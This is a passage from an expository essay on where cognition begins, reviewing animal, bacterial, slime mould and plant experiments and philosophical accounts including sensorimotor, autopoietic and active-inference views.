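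Later recordings from fruit flies provide better evidence on the size of the signal. In 2017 Anmo Kim, Gaby Maimon and colleagues recorded from visual cells that help a fly keep its gaze steady. During a turn in flight, these cells received motor signals that cancelled their expected response to the turn but left them sensitive to rotation in other directions. The amount of cancellation in each cell depended on how strongly it would have responded, so the signals were much more specific than a brief suppression of all visual responses.

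Dragonflies, which take about half a second to catch an insect in mid-air, appear to predict the effects of their own movements. In an experiment described by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute in 2014, Anthony Leonardo, Matteo Mischiati and their colleagues attached reflective markers to dragonflies and filmed them chasing either fruit flies or a bead on a pulley. The dragonflies turned their bodies to line up with the prey's path even when the prey flew straight. Scientists had expected them to keep the prey at a constant angle, as a guided missile does. These turns should have shifted the image of the prey across the dragonflies' eyes, but their heads turned at the same time and kept it centred. The head movements came too early to be a reaction to the shift, so the dragonflies must have predicted it. They used vision mainly to correct for unexpected moves by the prey.

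Lin and Leonardo (2017), in *Heuristic Rules Underlying Dragonfly Prey Selection and Interception*, describe much of the steering more simply. The dragonfly keeps the prey directly overhead, its body in line with the prey's flight, and its eyes on the prey. It then only has to match the prey's speed and rise to meet it. These rules resemble the fielder's, but they don't explain how the head can move before the eyes have registered an error. For that, the command to turn the body must also reach the neck in some form. A fixed connection that turned the head by the opposite amount might be enough, though it is debatable whether that counts as a model.

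None of this shows that a dragonfly can run its predictions while it sits on a reed. *Walknet, a bio-inspired controller for hexapod walking* suggests what else planning might require. Walknet controls a six-legged walker and copes with varied ground without planning. To help it handle problems that its ordinary reactions couldn't, researchers added a model of its own body that it could manipulate internally, and a mechanism for directing attention. They thought this probably went beyond the abilities of insects.

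### A spider that chooses its route first

Some jumping spiders hunt other spiders, and will take a long detour to reach one. In 2016 Fiona Cross and Robert Jackson tested 15 such species, including several of the genus *Portia*. They put each spider on top of a tower from which it could see two boxes, only one of which contained prey. The boxes were too far to jump to, and the platform below was surrounded by water, which these spiders avoid. The only dry routes were two roundabout walkways, one to each box. Once a spider had climbed down it could no longer see the prey, and it sometimes had to pass the start of the wrong walkway to reach the right one. All 15 species took the right walkway significantly more often than the wrong one.

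The spiders couldn't have followed the sight of the prey, and they had no chance to learn the route by trial and error. They had to pick a route from the tower and remember it, or at least remember where the prey was and work out the route on the way. In the 1990s Michael Tarsitano and colleagues had watched where *Portia* looks before it sets off. Its main eyes have a very narrow field of view, so it has to scan a scene piece by piece. When one of two routes had a gap in it, the spiders spent more time looking along the complete one. A spider could therefore pick its route by following a simple rule. It would look along whatever connects to the prey, start again at a gap, and then head for the near end of the unbroken path.

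On this explanation, the spider compares the routes by eye while both are in front of it, and goes offline only to carry out its choice from memory. It may never imagine walking either route. But it rejects one without trying it, which neither the leaf nor the ant does. Whether that counts as decoupled thought depends on how strictly one requires the thing being thought about to be absent. The same doubt applies to the people with aphantasia, who had the coloured balls in view throughout.

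### Rats at a junction

The best behavioural evidence that rats compare the results of their actions comes from a 1985 experiment by Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla. They taught rats to press a lever for one kind of food and pull a chain for another. Then, with the lever and chain out of reach, they fed the rats one of the foods and then made them ill. When the rats could press and pull again, they preferred the action that had earned the other food, even though neither action now produced any food.

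If the rats had only acquired habits of pressing and pulling, the illness should have made no difference, because neither action had ever led to it. Their choice depended on what each action would bring and how much they now wanted it. This meets the strict criterion, at least in a modest form. It doesn't show that the rats pictured themselves pressing the lever, since a lookup table with two rows could supply the predictions. But Christopher Adams found in 1982 that after long practice, rats kept pressing a lever for food that now made them ill. The same animal can therefore choose by predicted results at first and act from habit a few weeks later, so it matters whether the criterion applies to creatures or to episodes.

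Recordings from the hippocampus, a brain structure that supports memory and navigation, suggest how a rat might predict the results of longer actions. Many hippocampal cells are place cells, which are each most active when the rat is in a particular spot. Researchers can work out where the rat is from the activity of many place cells at once. In 2007 Adam Johnson and David Redish did this as rats reached a fork in a maze. When a rat paused there, the position decoded from its place cells moved ahead of it, first down one arm and then down the other. It looked as though the rat was mentally trying out both routes before taking either.

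Later results make that reading less certain. Kenneth Kay, Loren Frank and colleagues found in 2020 that hippocampal activity could switch between two upcoming paths about eight times a second, even while a rat was running. Such regular switching could be part of a constant background rhythm and need not mean that the rat is hesitating between options. It does show that the hippocampus can represent paths the rat is not on, one after another, but it is unclear whether the rat uses these representations to decide.

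The hippocampus also produces much faster sequences, called replay, when a rat stops to rest or eat. Brad Pfeiffer and David Foster reported in 2013 that when rats in an open arena were about to return to a remembered feeding place, these sequences tended to run from the rat's position towards that place. They often matched the path the rat then took, even from starting points it had not used before. In 2022 John Widloski and Foster moved barriers in an arena and found that replay went around their new positions. A recording of past runs would not have adapted so quickly, so the sequences seem to come from something more like a model.

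But Anna Gillespie, Frank and colleagues concluded in 2021 that replay helps to store memories and does not directly guide the next choice. Their rats had to choose among several arms of a maze as the location of the reward changed. Replay before a choice favoured arms that had been rewarding in the past and arms that the rat had not visited lately, but it did not predict which arm the rat would enter. Memory storage would explain these results without planning. A defender of planning could reply that an animal comparing options should also represent the ones it rejects, but researchers would then still need to find out how replay is related to the decision.

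In 2023 Chongxi Lai, Albert Lee and colleagues tested whether a rat can bring a place to mind on purpose. Rats ran on a treadmill ball surrounded by a screen showing a virtual arena, while the researchers trained a computer to recognize which patterns of hippocampal activity went with which positions. They then disconnected the ball, so a rat could move through the arena only if its hippocampus produced the pattern for somewhere else, such as a goal. In another task, the rat's position stayed fixed and its hippocampal activity moved an object on the screen. Rats succeeded at both tasks and could keep the object near a goal for several seconds.

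Conditioning might account for some of this. People and animals can learn to control many internal signals if they see the effect and get a reward. But the goal kept changing position, so no single pattern of activity would have earned the rewards, and the computer was using the rats' existing map of the arena. The rats seem to have activated the right part of that map when they needed it. However, the screen showed them the arena and gave them constant feedback, so they were decoupled from the place only in the sense that they weren't there. Activating one goal location also involves no comparison. The experiment still provides evidence that an animal can choose what its internal model represents, a choice Grush left to unspecified executive processes.

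### Tools for later

Apes and some birds have passed tests that look much more like planning. In 2006 Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call taught bonobos and orangutans to use a tool to get food out of an apparatus. They then blocked access to the apparatus and offered a choice of suitable and unsuitable tools before the apes left the room. When the apes were allowed back an hour later, they could get the food only if they had taken a suitable tool and brought it back. They did so more often than chance, and in one version some did so after a night's sleep.

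Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath ran a similar test on five ravens in 2017. The birds learned to open a box by dropping a stone into it. With the box gone, they chose the stone from a tray that also held other objects, and used it when the box returned 15 minutes later. They also succeeded when the delay was 17 hours, and when they had to save a token that a person would exchange for food.

Johan Lind argued in 2018 that ordinary associative learning can produce these results. In his computer model, a thing that regularly leads to food gains value of its own. One of the model's two learning rules is

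w ← w + α(u + w′ − w)

where w is the learned value of the stone, u is the built-in value of whatever comes next, w′ is the learned value of whatever comes next, and α is the speed of learning. Suppose food has a built-in value of 10 and no learned value, and α is 0.5. Each time the stone leads to food, its learned value moves halfway towards 10, so it rises from 0 to 5, then to 7.5 and then to 8.75. The other objects on the tray have never led to food, so their value is still 0. A bird that takes the most valuable object will take the stone, even if it has no idea that the box is coming back.

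The model means that choosing the stone is poor evidence of planning, though it doesn't prove that ravens learn this way. A better test would make different objects correct on different occasions, and in 2020 Markus Boeckle and colleagues reported one with New Caledonian crows. The crows saw a baited apparatus, chose one of five objects five minutes later, and got access to the apparatus ten minutes after that. They picked the right tool for whichever apparatus they had seen, and ignored tools that had been useful before. The general value of a tool can't explain this. But the crows might still have learned a rule that links the sight of each apparatus to a tool, which would be a rather sophisticated delayed response.

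Caroline Raby, Nicola Clayton and colleagues (2007) confined western scrub-jays overnight so that they woke in one of two compartments, one that always provided breakfast and one that never did. When the jays unexpectedly got pine nuts to hide one evening, they hid more of them in the compartment without breakfast, although they had never been rewarded for hiding food there. The remaining simple explanation is that jays tend to hide food in places they associate with hunger. That tendency would prepare them for the morning without any thought of it, as a clock prepares a leaf for dawn.

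### Pretend juice

Pretence differs from planning because it concerns things that don't exist at all, rather than things that don't exist yet. Until recently, most of the evidence for pretence in animals was anecdotal, such as a report of a chimpanzee dragging an imaginary toy on a string. In 2026, Amalia Bastos and Christopher Krupenye published experiments with Kanzi, a bonobo who had learned to communicate with people using symbols and could respond to spoken English.

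An experimenter pretended to pour juice from an empty jug into two empty, transparent cups. She then pretended to tip the juice out of one cup and asked the bonobo Kanzi where the juice was. He pointed to the other cup about two-thirds of the time, more often than chance. He did about as well when the experimenter pretended to put a grape in one of two containers. To check whether he thought there was real juice that he couldn't see, the researchers offered him a choice between a cup of real juice and a cup of pretend juice. He took the real juice nearly four times out of five.

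Kanzi therefore seems to have kept track of something imaginary without mistaking it for something real. But he might have been tracking the experimenter's gestures instead. A rule such as "choose the cup that she filled and did not empty" gives the right answer when applied to her hand movements, and Kanzi had a lifetime's experience of what people's pouring movements mean. He was also one animal with a very unusual upbringing, so his performance is better evidence of what a bonobo brain can do than of how bonobos usually behave.

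Even on the most generous interpretation, this sort of pretence doesn't meet the strict criterion by itself. The juice is entirely absent, but Kanzi only had to remember where it was, not work out what would happen if he did one thing or another. The rats with the lever and chain, by contrast, compared two actions, but they had done both many times, and the lever and chain were right in front of them.

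### Four places to draw the line

If a delayed response is enough for cognition, the flytrap is cognitive, and so is the bacterium that compares two concentrations a moment apart. Requiring timed anticipation would hardly be more selective. Bechtel thinks most organisms use a clock to regulate their behaviour, and his examples include cyanobacteria, which fix nitrogen at night. Neither criterion works for a theorist who wants offline processing to distinguish cognition from the rest of life.

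Requiring prediction during action would exclude plants, as far as anyone knows, because such prediction needs a signal from the organism's own movement commands to its senses. It would include fruit flies and dragonflies, and perhaps crickets. One advantage of this criterion is that experimenters can trace the relevant connections in an insect's nervous system. But it drops the requirement that a thinker be able to think beyond its present situation, since these predictions may be useless to an animal that isn't moving.

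Rats' choice between lever and chain meets the strict criterion, which requires an organism to compare alternatives before acting. Apes, crows and jays probably meet it too, although the best-known planning experiments can still be explained without planning. *Portia* meets it only if comparing routes that are in view counts. The question is open for most other animals, because few species have faced a test that an animal would fail by relying on a habit, a clock or a trace.

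## Why do others count adaptive coupling as cognition?

Many biologists and philosophers count the bacterium *E. coli* as cognitive because of how it steers towards food, even though it never weighs up options. They disagree about which feature makes it cognitive, and others who share their biological outlook deny that it is. Few dispute the facts, since this is one of the most thoroughly studied behaviours in biology.

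### How a bacterium climbs towards food

*E. coli* swims by turning long, stiff filaments called flagella. A cell typically has one to eight, each with a motor that turns it about 100 times a second, according to *A Multi-Scale Approach to Modeling E. coli Chemotaxis*. When all the motors turn anticlockwise, the filaments form a bundle and drive the cell forwards. This movement, called a run, lasts about a second. When a motor switches to clockwise, its filament leaves the bundle and the cell tumbles for about a tenth of a second. It then runs in a new, random direction, on average about 60 degrees from the old one.

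The cell gradually moves towards areas with more food, a behaviour called chemotaxis. It does this by comparing the present concentration with that of a few seconds ago, according to *Importance of Multiple Methylation Sites in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis*. *Rhizobial Chemotaxis and Motility Systems at Work in the Soil* explains that the cell is too small to detect a difference in concentration between its two ends while swimming. If the concentration has risen, the cell swims for longer before its next tumble. Suppose a cell in a narrow channel runs for 1.5 seconds when it happens to head towards the food and for 1 second when it heads away. After one run each way, it is half a second's swimming closer, so it eventually reaches the food even though half its runs go the wrong way.

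The comparison relies on two sets of chemical reactions, one much faster than the other. The fast set begins at the receptors, proteins that span the cell membrane. *Principles of Minimal Cognition* (Van Duijn, Keijzer and Franken, 2006) puts the number of receptors at about 8,000. They come in five types, and Tar and Tsr are the most plentiful, according to *Chemotaxis in Escherichia coli*.

*Quantitative Modeling of Escherichia coli Chemotactic Motion in Environments Varying in Space* describes the next steps. An enzyme attached to the receptors, CheA, adds phosphate groups to itself and passes them to a smaller protein, CheY. CheY with a phosphate attached drifts to the motors and makes them more likely to turn clockwise, which makes the cell tumble. Another enzyme, CheZ, removes the phosphate from CheY. When food molecules bind to the receptors, CheA becomes less active, less CheY carries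 a phosphate, and the cell keeps running. These reactions take milliseconds.

The slow reactions provide the memory. The enzyme CheR attaches small chemical tags, called methyl groups, to the receptors, and CheB removes them. The tags make CheA more active. CheB needs phosphate from CheA to work well, so when food makes CheA less active, CheB removes fewer tags, and they accumulate until CheA is as active as before. This takes seconds to minutes, and in the meantime the number of tags still reflects the earlier food concentration.

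In a simplified model of such a memory, the cell tumbles less often the further the present concentration, c, is above the remembered one, m, and m closes half the gap every second. If c jumps from 10 to 14 and stays there, the gap is 4, then 2, then 1, then 0.5. The cell tumbles less for a few seconds and then returns to its usual rate, although the concentration is still 14. If c instead rises by 1 every second because the cell is swimming towards the food, the gap approaches 2 and tumbles stay rare until the climb ends. The cell can therefore respond to changes whether food is scarce or plentiful. According to *An Agent-Based Model of Signal Transduction in Bacterial Chemotaxis*, the cell responds when the share of receptors with a molecule attached changes by only about one part in a thousand.

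None of this meets the strict criterion. The cell never compares two directions and can't choose one. It controls only how soon it changes direction.

### Is living enough?

In the 1970s, the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela gave the widest definition of cognition. They described living things as autopoietic, or self-producing. A cell's reactions make its membrane, and the membrane keeps in the chemicals that the reactions need. Such a system responds appropriately to changes in its surroundings while preserving its own organization. For Maturana and Varela, this is enough for cognition. They write that "living as a process is a process of cognition" (quoted in Sims, *A Continuum of Intentionality*). On this view, *E. coli* would be cognitive even if it never swam.

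Van Duijn and colleagues object that this definition replaces the problem of explaining cognition with the problem of explaining life. It also doesn't help distinguish what a rabbit does from what a carrot does. Barandiaran and Moreno, in *On What Makes Certain Dynamical Systems Cognitive*, add that cognitive failure differs from biological failure. Someone who misreads a map gets lost, but her cells keep producing themselves.

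In *The biogenic approach to cognition* (2006), Pamela Lyon proposes a method for studying cognition, whereas Maturana and Varela define it. The anthropogenic approach, which she contrasts with her own, takes human cognition as its model and looks for the same abilities in other creatures. The biogenic approach starts from the principles of biology, asks what cognition does for an organism, and works towards the human case. Maturana and Varela's theory is biogenic. Sims describes another family of biogenic theories, in which cognition guides an organism in keeping its temperature, energy supply and other conditions steady. A biogenic theorist can therefore accept that all life is cognitive or draw a line somewhere within it.

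### Cognition as controlled movement

Van Duijn and colleagues count chemotaxis in *E. coli* as cognition, but not the bacterium's switch to digesting lactose. *E. coli* normally feeds on glucose. When glucose is scarce and lactose is plentiful, it switches on a group of genes, the *lac* operon, that let it digest lactose instead. This is a useful response to its environment, but it changes only the chemical reactions that make up the cell's metabolism. In chemotaxis, the cell moves to a place where its metabolism will work better. Van Duijn and colleagues call this control of movement by the senses sensorimotor coordination, and they take it to be the minimal form of cognition.

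This explains why they count chemotaxis as cognitive but not the switch to lactose, a distinction that Maturana and Varela's definition cannot explain. It is less clear that this difference separates cognition from non-cognition. Like chemotaxis, the switch to lactose depends on detecting conditions outside the cell and improves the cell's prospects. Someone who doesn't already think that cognition is about movement could reasonably ask why swimming to better food should count when preparing to digest different food does not.

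In the 1960s, the philosopher Hans Jonas offered a reason when he pointed out that animals move faster and further than plants, and that their movements are intermittent, varied and reversible. Together with senses that work at a distance, such movement gives an animal access to a space in which it can act. A fly can head for something sweet on the far side of a room and dodge a hand on the way. A root that grows downwards also benefits from the layout of its surroundings, but it may be responding only to gravity at its own tip.

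Calvo Garzón and Keijzer discuss Jonas's argument in connection with five constraints on cognition, which they draw from research on embodied agents:

1. Metabolism makes some things good and others bad for the organism.
2. Cognition begins with exploiting the way these things are spread out in space and time.
3. The organism does this through free and reversible movement, which its senses help to control.
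4. This control works online in its basic form, but can expand to include offline control.
5. It is organized as a whole, and is not a collection of separate responses to separate stimuli.

The fourth constraint conflicts with Clark and Grush's criterion because it makes offline control an optional extension. Calvo Garzón and Keijzer consider *E. coli* a plausible case of minimal cognition. Plants satisfy the first two constraints, since they metabolize and grow towards what they need. The third is difficult for them because they can't move about freely.

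Calvo Garzón and Keijzer argue that plants can do by growth much of what animals do by moving. A root that meets an obstacle grows sideways and periodically tries to turn down again, much as a simple robot follows a wall by repeatedly steering into it. They also cite evidence that one zone near the root tip combines many signals and shows synchronized electrical activity, which is relevant to the fifth constraint. Charles Darwin compared the root tip to the brain of a simple animal in 1880. Calvo Garzón and Keijzer conclude that plants are minimally cognitive, but this requires loosening the third constraint, which loses part of Jonas's point. An animal can walk out of a barren patch, whereas a plant can only grow new roots elsewhere.

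### Decoupled from metabolism

Barandiaran and Moreno deny that chemotaxis is cognition, although they argue that a self-producing cell has goals of its own. A thermostat continues to exist whatever the room's temperature, so its target matters only to the people who set it. A cell exists only as long as it keeps its internal conditions within certain limits, and this gives it a purpose that doesn't depend on an observer. Barandiaran and Moreno consider that purpose biological, however, and hold that cognition needs a further set of goals.

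They base these goals in the nervous system, which they describe as "hierarchically decoupled" from metabolism. Metabolism builds the nervous system and keeps it running but does not determine its activity from moment to moment. Knowing what other neurons are doing and how the body is engaging with its surroundings helps much more in predicting which neurons will fire next than knowing the state of the kidneys.

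Decoupling from metabolism has little to do with decoupled thought, because a nervous system can be decoupled from metabolism and still be tightly coupled to the environment, as the fielder's is while she runs for the ball.

Moreno and his colleagues had argued that bacteria lack even this kind of decoupling, because changes in a bacterium's swimming are just changes in its metabolic pathways. Van Duijn and colleagues reply that the signalling system that controls the flagella has its own organization, as a nervous system does, even though metabolism supplies its energy. The reply is limited but seems fair. If what matters is a function that neurons perform, critics have to show that the bacterium's proteins don't perform it. Barandiaran and Moreno allow that something other than neurons could perform this function.

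However, they require more than a separate control system. In their account, patterns of neural activity sustain particular ways of behaving, which in turn help sustain the patterns. As the patterns come to depend on one another, they form a web of habits and expectations. The parts of the nervous system that regulate the body, which are closely involved in emotion, at first strengthen or weaken patterns according to how those patterns affect the body. Later these parts also help keep the web coherent. Cognition begins when preserving this web becomes the main source of regulation in the nervous system. The simplest nervous systems may therefore fail the test, as *E. coli* does.

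Barandiaran and Moreno give the example of a dog called Coggy, who is usually friendly to strangers but barks at his owner, Phil, because Phil has come home smelling different. They argue that Coggy is reacting to the breakdown of his habitual way of recognizing Phil, not protecting his metabolism. This isn't fully convincing, since wariness of an unexpected smell could easily help keep a dog safe. They acknowledge that nobody has studied the overall organization of brain activity on the scale needed to test their hypothesis.

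They use the same dog to criticize Randall Beer's work on "minimally cognitive behavior". Beer uses artificial evolution to design simple simulated agents, each with a small neural network that controls its body. In a well-known case from 2003, an agent moves from side to side to catch falling circles and avoid falling diamonds. The agents are simple enough for researchers to analyse network, body and environment together as one dynamical system. Beer defines minimally cognitive behaviour as "the simplest behavior that raises cognitively interesting issues". Barandiaran and Moreno object that one could evolve a robot that barked whenever its owner smelled different, yet had no web of habits to disturb. Beer's phrase works better as advice on what to model than as a definition of cognition, against which this would be a good objection. We can't use it to settle whether *E. coli* is cognitive,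 because people differ about which issues are interesting.

### Letting organisms set the limits

Keijzer has since proposed a much wider domain than sensorimotor coordination. He suggests separating the word "cognition" from "mind" and revising its meaning in light of biology, much as geologists changed their idea of a continent once they had evidence that continents move. He wants cognitive scientists to study what living systems in general have in common, without first deciding which are really cognitive.

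Keijzer coined the word "cobolism", as a companion to metabolism, to describe what cognitive science should study. An organism's cobolism is everything it uses to maintain the conditions its metabolism needs. In *E. coli* this includes the cell wall, receptors and flagella. In larger organisms it includes nervous systems, the structure of leaves and the capture of prey. It also covers processes inside the body. For example, researchers can alter the electrical pattern across a flatworm's cells so that the worm regrows with two heads when they cut it in half, and does so again when they cut it again. For Keijzer, how a body regains a particular shape is as legitimate a topic for cognitive science as how an animal finds its nest.

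Keijzer doesn't offer cobolism as a definition of cognition. Cobolism is compatible with the claim that only a few organisms consider options before acting. It conflicts only with deciding in advance that all the others lack cognition.

### The case for starting with bacteria

One argument for the wide views is that human cognition evolved gradually from simpler abilities. The single-celled *Paramecium* controls its swimming with electrical impulses much like those in nerve cells, and Calvo Garzón and Keijzer point out that the main components of nervous systems existed before nervous systems did. This makes it reasonable to look for the origins of thought in such organisms. But gradual change can still produce a new ability. Birds' wings, for example, evolved by small steps from limbs that couldn't be used to fly at all.

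Another argument is that behaviour that looks rigid is often complex. Dennett and Douglas Hofstadter used the digger wasp *Sphex* as an example of rigid behaviour, because it supposedly repeats the same routine endlessly if an experimenter keeps interfering with it. Van Duijn and colleagues question the evidence for this anecdote, and argue that calling such animals mechanical ignores how complex their behaviour is. However, a complicated mechanism can produce a simple response. *Identification of the governing equation of stimulus-response data for run-and-tumble dynamics* (2025) reports that some models of *E. coli*'s chemistry use up to 158 equations, while one or two can often describe the signalling that mainly controls its movement. The complexity of the chemistry therefore doesn't show that the bacterium's behaviour is flexible.

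Van Duijn and colleagues also argue that bacteria share perception, memory and action with people, and so satisfy even Neisser's definition of cognition. But tape recorders seem to satisfy that definition too. Whether the words "perception" and "memory" apply to bacteria is also part of the dispute. Someone who doubts that *E. coli* is cognitive will probably say that it detects food without perceiving it.

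The remaining argument is that starting from humans biases the result. Sims illustrates this with two accounts of perception. The philosopher Tyler Burge requires perceptual states that can be accurate or inaccurate, a condition he takes from a science based largely on human perception. He concludes that perception extends as far as spiders and their relatives. Paco Calvo and colleagues ask what perception does to keep an organism alive, and they count plants as perceivers. The starting point clearly affects the answer, but starting from bacteria can bias it too, because a theorist who looks for what bacteria share with people is unlikely to arrive at planning.

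### A cell that compares two options

The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a harder test for the strict view than *E. coli* because it seems to compare options. It is a single large cell with many nuclei and no neurons. In *Decision-making without a brain*, Reid, MacDonald and colleagues (2016) gave it a version of the two-armed bandit, a problem in which a gambler has to find out which of two slot machines pays better.

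Researchers placed a piece of slime mould between two strips, each 31 mm long and made of 1 mm blocks of jelly. Some blocks contained oats and the rest had no food. A camera took a picture every ten minutes for up to two days. The strip whose end the mould reached first counted as its choice. When the strips were equally good, the mould explored both equally. When one had eight blocks of food and the other had one, it explored briefly and then kept to the better strip.

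Reid and colleagues then compared its movements with ten possible rules, ranging from repeating the last move to a method that is provably optimal. The mould seemed to favour each strip in proportion to the food it had already found there. If it has found R blocks of food on the right and L on the left, the rule gives the probability that it will move right next as

(R + 1) / (R + L + 2)

With three finds on the right and one on the left, the probability is 4/6, or about 67 per cent. The added numbers make it one half before any finds.

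Reid and colleagues conclude that the mould compares the quality of its options, and the rule supports this. But the mould learns about each strip by going there, which makes it more like Dennett's Skinnerian creatures than his Popperian ones. The rule contains no prediction of the kind the strict criterion requires.

### Does the definition admit too much?

The philosopher Fred Adams made the best-known case against the wide views in a 2018 article. He accepts that plants and bacteria use information to control their behaviour, but so does a garage door that stops closing when a sensor detects something in the way. He sees no important difference between the door and plants that fold their leaves when the temperature drops. He thinks cognition requires beliefs and concepts. In his view, it is harmless for biologists to say metaphorically that a plant learns or decides, but not to mean it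 literally.

Adams's requirement differs from Clark and Grush's. A person can apply a concept online, for example by recognizing the thing in front of her as a cup, and a rat might compare the results of two actions without having what Adams would call a concept. Adams is closer to what he calls the traditional view, on which cognition takes place in the brain after perception and before the control of movement, as he puts it in the abstract of a 2014 talk (reproduced on PhilEvents).

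The wide views can exclude the garage door because a door, unlike an organism, doesn't have to keep working in order to go on existing. The same reasoning excludes the materials in *Minimal Model Explanations of Cognition*, which propel themselves, follow gradients, avoid obstacles and coordinate in groups, but are not alive and have no metabolism to maintain. They would be a problem for a definition of cognition based on behaviour alone. Adams could reply that needing to maintain itself makes a system alive but doesn't make it think. This seems to be the central disagreement, and more facts about chemotaxis won't resolve it.

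Segundo-Ortin and Calvo, in *Are plants cognitive?*, dispute the comparison with the door. They report that plants monitor and combine more than 20 features of their surroundings. In one experiment, the roots of thale cress grew down through ordinary jelly towards a salty layer, then curved upwards before they reached it. In another, researchers simulated different neighbours for the creeping plant *Potentilla reptans*. It grew upwards most among neighbours it could outgrow, produced the largest leaf area under tall, dense ones, and spread sideways among tall, sparse ones.

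They also describe an experiment in which pea plants had some of their roots in a pot with a constant supply of nutrients and the rest in a pot where the supply varied. The plants grew more roots in the constant pot if it met their needs, and more in the variable pot if it didn't. Both responses make sense. Suppose a plant needs 4 units of nutrients. A pot that always supplies 3 is never enough, whereas one that supplies either 0 or 6 might be. If the choice is between a constant 5 and either 2 or 8, the constant pot is safer. But natural selection could have given peas a rule that favours variable soil when nutrients are short, in which case they wouldn't need to work out the odds.

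Segundo-Ortin and Calvo acknowledge a similar difficulty. A root might respond to gravity unless there is too much salt, in which case the salt signal overrides the gravity signal. A garage door with two sensors could work the same way. They think researchers need more experiments to find out which plant behaviour follows such simple rules.

Segundo-Ortin and Calvo's other reply concerns Adams's treatment of *Lavatera*, whose leaves turn at night towards the coming sunrise. Adams doubts that this is cognitive anticipation because he doubts that the plant represents the future. They answer that whether a plant anticipates sunrise is a separate question from how it does so. If cognition requires representations by definition, then any theory that explains cognition without them is wrong before anyone has tested it. This is a good objection to Adams's argument, though it doesn't show that the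 leaf's anticipation is cognitive.

Sims concedes more. He agrees with Adams that the mark of the cognitive is intentionality, meaning that a state is directed at something, but denies that it has to involve concepts. He proposes a continuum that runs from weak intentionality, in internal processes that prepare an organism for conditions it has not yet met and needs to seek or avoid, to strong intentionality, in states with conceptual content that an organism can use offline. A state's place on the continuum depends on how far into the future it can be directed while still guiding behaviour. Sims adds that this definition wouldn't make everything an organism does cognitive, even if every organism had some cognition.

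This makes decoupled thought part of cognition without requiring it for all cognition. But how far ahead an organism looks is a poor measure of decoupled thought. *Lavatera* prepares for a sunrise several hours away without comparing any alternatives, while a climber choosing between two handholds may be looking only a few seconds ahead.

Segundo Ortin (2025), in *The Philosophy of Plant Cognition*, adopts a definition on which an organism makes a decision if it chooses between alternatives by evaluating them using information it has gathered. This definition doesn't require an organism to predict the results of actions it hasn't tried, so the slime mould meets it. Segundo Ortin also rejects the idea that cognition needs a brain, because different structures can perform the same function. If he is right, plants' lack of neurons doesn't count against them, but researchers still have to show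 that plants perform the functions in question.

Some of the evidence he reviews concerns memory. The sensitive plant *Mimosa pudica* folds its leaves when it falls. After repeated harmless drops of 15 cm it stops folding them, and some plants still showed the effect 28 days later. A Venus flytrap produces digestive enzymes only after prey has touched its hairs five times. These are longer or more elaborate versions of the delayed response. Learning by association would be more than a delayed response, but Segundo Ortin thinks researchers can't yet confirm or refute it in plants. A laboratory at the University of Murcia has identified eleven weaknesses in the methods used to test for it in peas, and is repeating the original experiment with transparent mazes and continuous filming.

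## Can active inference say where cognition begins?

Two groups of researchers have used active inference to reach opposite conclusions about whether bacteria are cognitive. According to this theory of behaviour, organisms perceive and act to reduce the mismatch between their sensory input and a model of what causes it. Corcoran, Pezzulo and Hohwy (2020), in *From allostatic agents to counterfactual cognisers*, argue that only organisms able to consider alternatives are cognitive. Kiverstein and Sims (2021), in *Is free-energy minimisation the mark of the cognitive?*, argue that cognition may be as old as life. Pezzulo also traced knowledge back to predicted action, and Sims proposed a continuum of intentionality.

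### Giving a plan a score

Active inference grew out of the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle, which starts from the fact that an organism can survive in only a few of its possible states. The principle treats each organism as having, or being, a generative model, which is a probabilistic model of how hidden causes, including the organism's own actions, produce its sensory input. A fish's model gives a high probability to the sensations of being in water and a very low one to those of lying on a beach.

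The surprise of a sensation is the negative natural logarithm of its probability, measured in nats. A sensation with a probability of 0.5 has a surprise of 0.69 nats, and one with a probability of 0.01 has a surprise of 4.6 nats. A fish keeps its surprise low by staying in the water, where its sensations are more probable. In active inference, an organism "expects" and "prefers" the same states, and neither word implies consciousness.

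To calculate surprise exactly, the fish would have to consider every possible cause of a sensation. Free energy is easier to calculate because it depends only on the sensation, the model and the current estimate of the cause. It is never lower than surprise, so keeping it low keeps surprise low. An organism can lower free energy by improving its estimate, which is perception, or by acting to change what it senses.

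Free energy concerns sensations that have already arrived. A plan needs a score for sensations that haven't, and this is its expected free energy, G:

G = −(expected information gain) − (expected log preference)

The information gain is how much the plan would reduce uncertainty about the world. The log preference is the logarithm of the probability the model gives an outcome, so it is at most zero and is more negative for less welcome outcomes. *Modelling ourselves* (Pezzulo and Sims, 2021) calls these the epistemic and pragmatic parts. An organism that follows the theory chooses the plan with the lowest G.

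Suppose a woman has a birthday card for a friend who is equally likely to have moved to a new flat or stayed in the old one. She can post the card to the old flat at once, or she can ring the friend's sister first and miss the last collection. Posting the card tells her nothing about where the friend lives. Ringing tells her which flat it is, which gives her ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, of information. Her expected log preference is −0.7 for posting at once and −1.0 for ringing first, because she hates sending cards late.

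| Plan | Expected information gain | Expected log preference | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post at once | 0 | −0.7 | 0.7 |
| Ring first | 0.69 | −1.0 | 0.31 |

She rings first. If information counted for nothing, the scores would be 0.7 and 1.0, and she would post the card.

### Three imaginary creatures

Corcoran and colleagues begin with the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's environmental complexity thesis. In 1996, he argued that cognition evolved to help organisms deal with varied or changeable environments by giving them "the ability to do a lot of different things, in different conditions". Only variation that affects an organism's prospects matters. A bacterium that can live equally well on two sugars gains nothing by telling them apart. Godfrey-Smith thinks that everything with a mind is alive, though not everything alive has a mind, and that cognition blends gradually into other biological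 processes. In his view, bacteria have "proto-cognition" at most. Corcoran and colleagues interpret complexity as uncertainty and look for a definite boundary.

The simplest way to deal with uncertainty is homeostasis, which corrects a disturbance after it has happened, as sweating cools an overheated body. Allostasis regulates the body before a need arises. Ivan Pavlov found, for example, that the stomach and pancreas release digestive enzymes before food arrives. Likewise, an animal that notices a predator prepares its body for flight although nothing inside it has gone wrong yet. Corcoran and colleagues describe one account in which simple reflexes keep variables such as blood pressure within a range, and higher brain circuits shift that range to suit what is coming. None of this has to involve deliberation. A horse, for example, grows its winter coat in response to shortening days.

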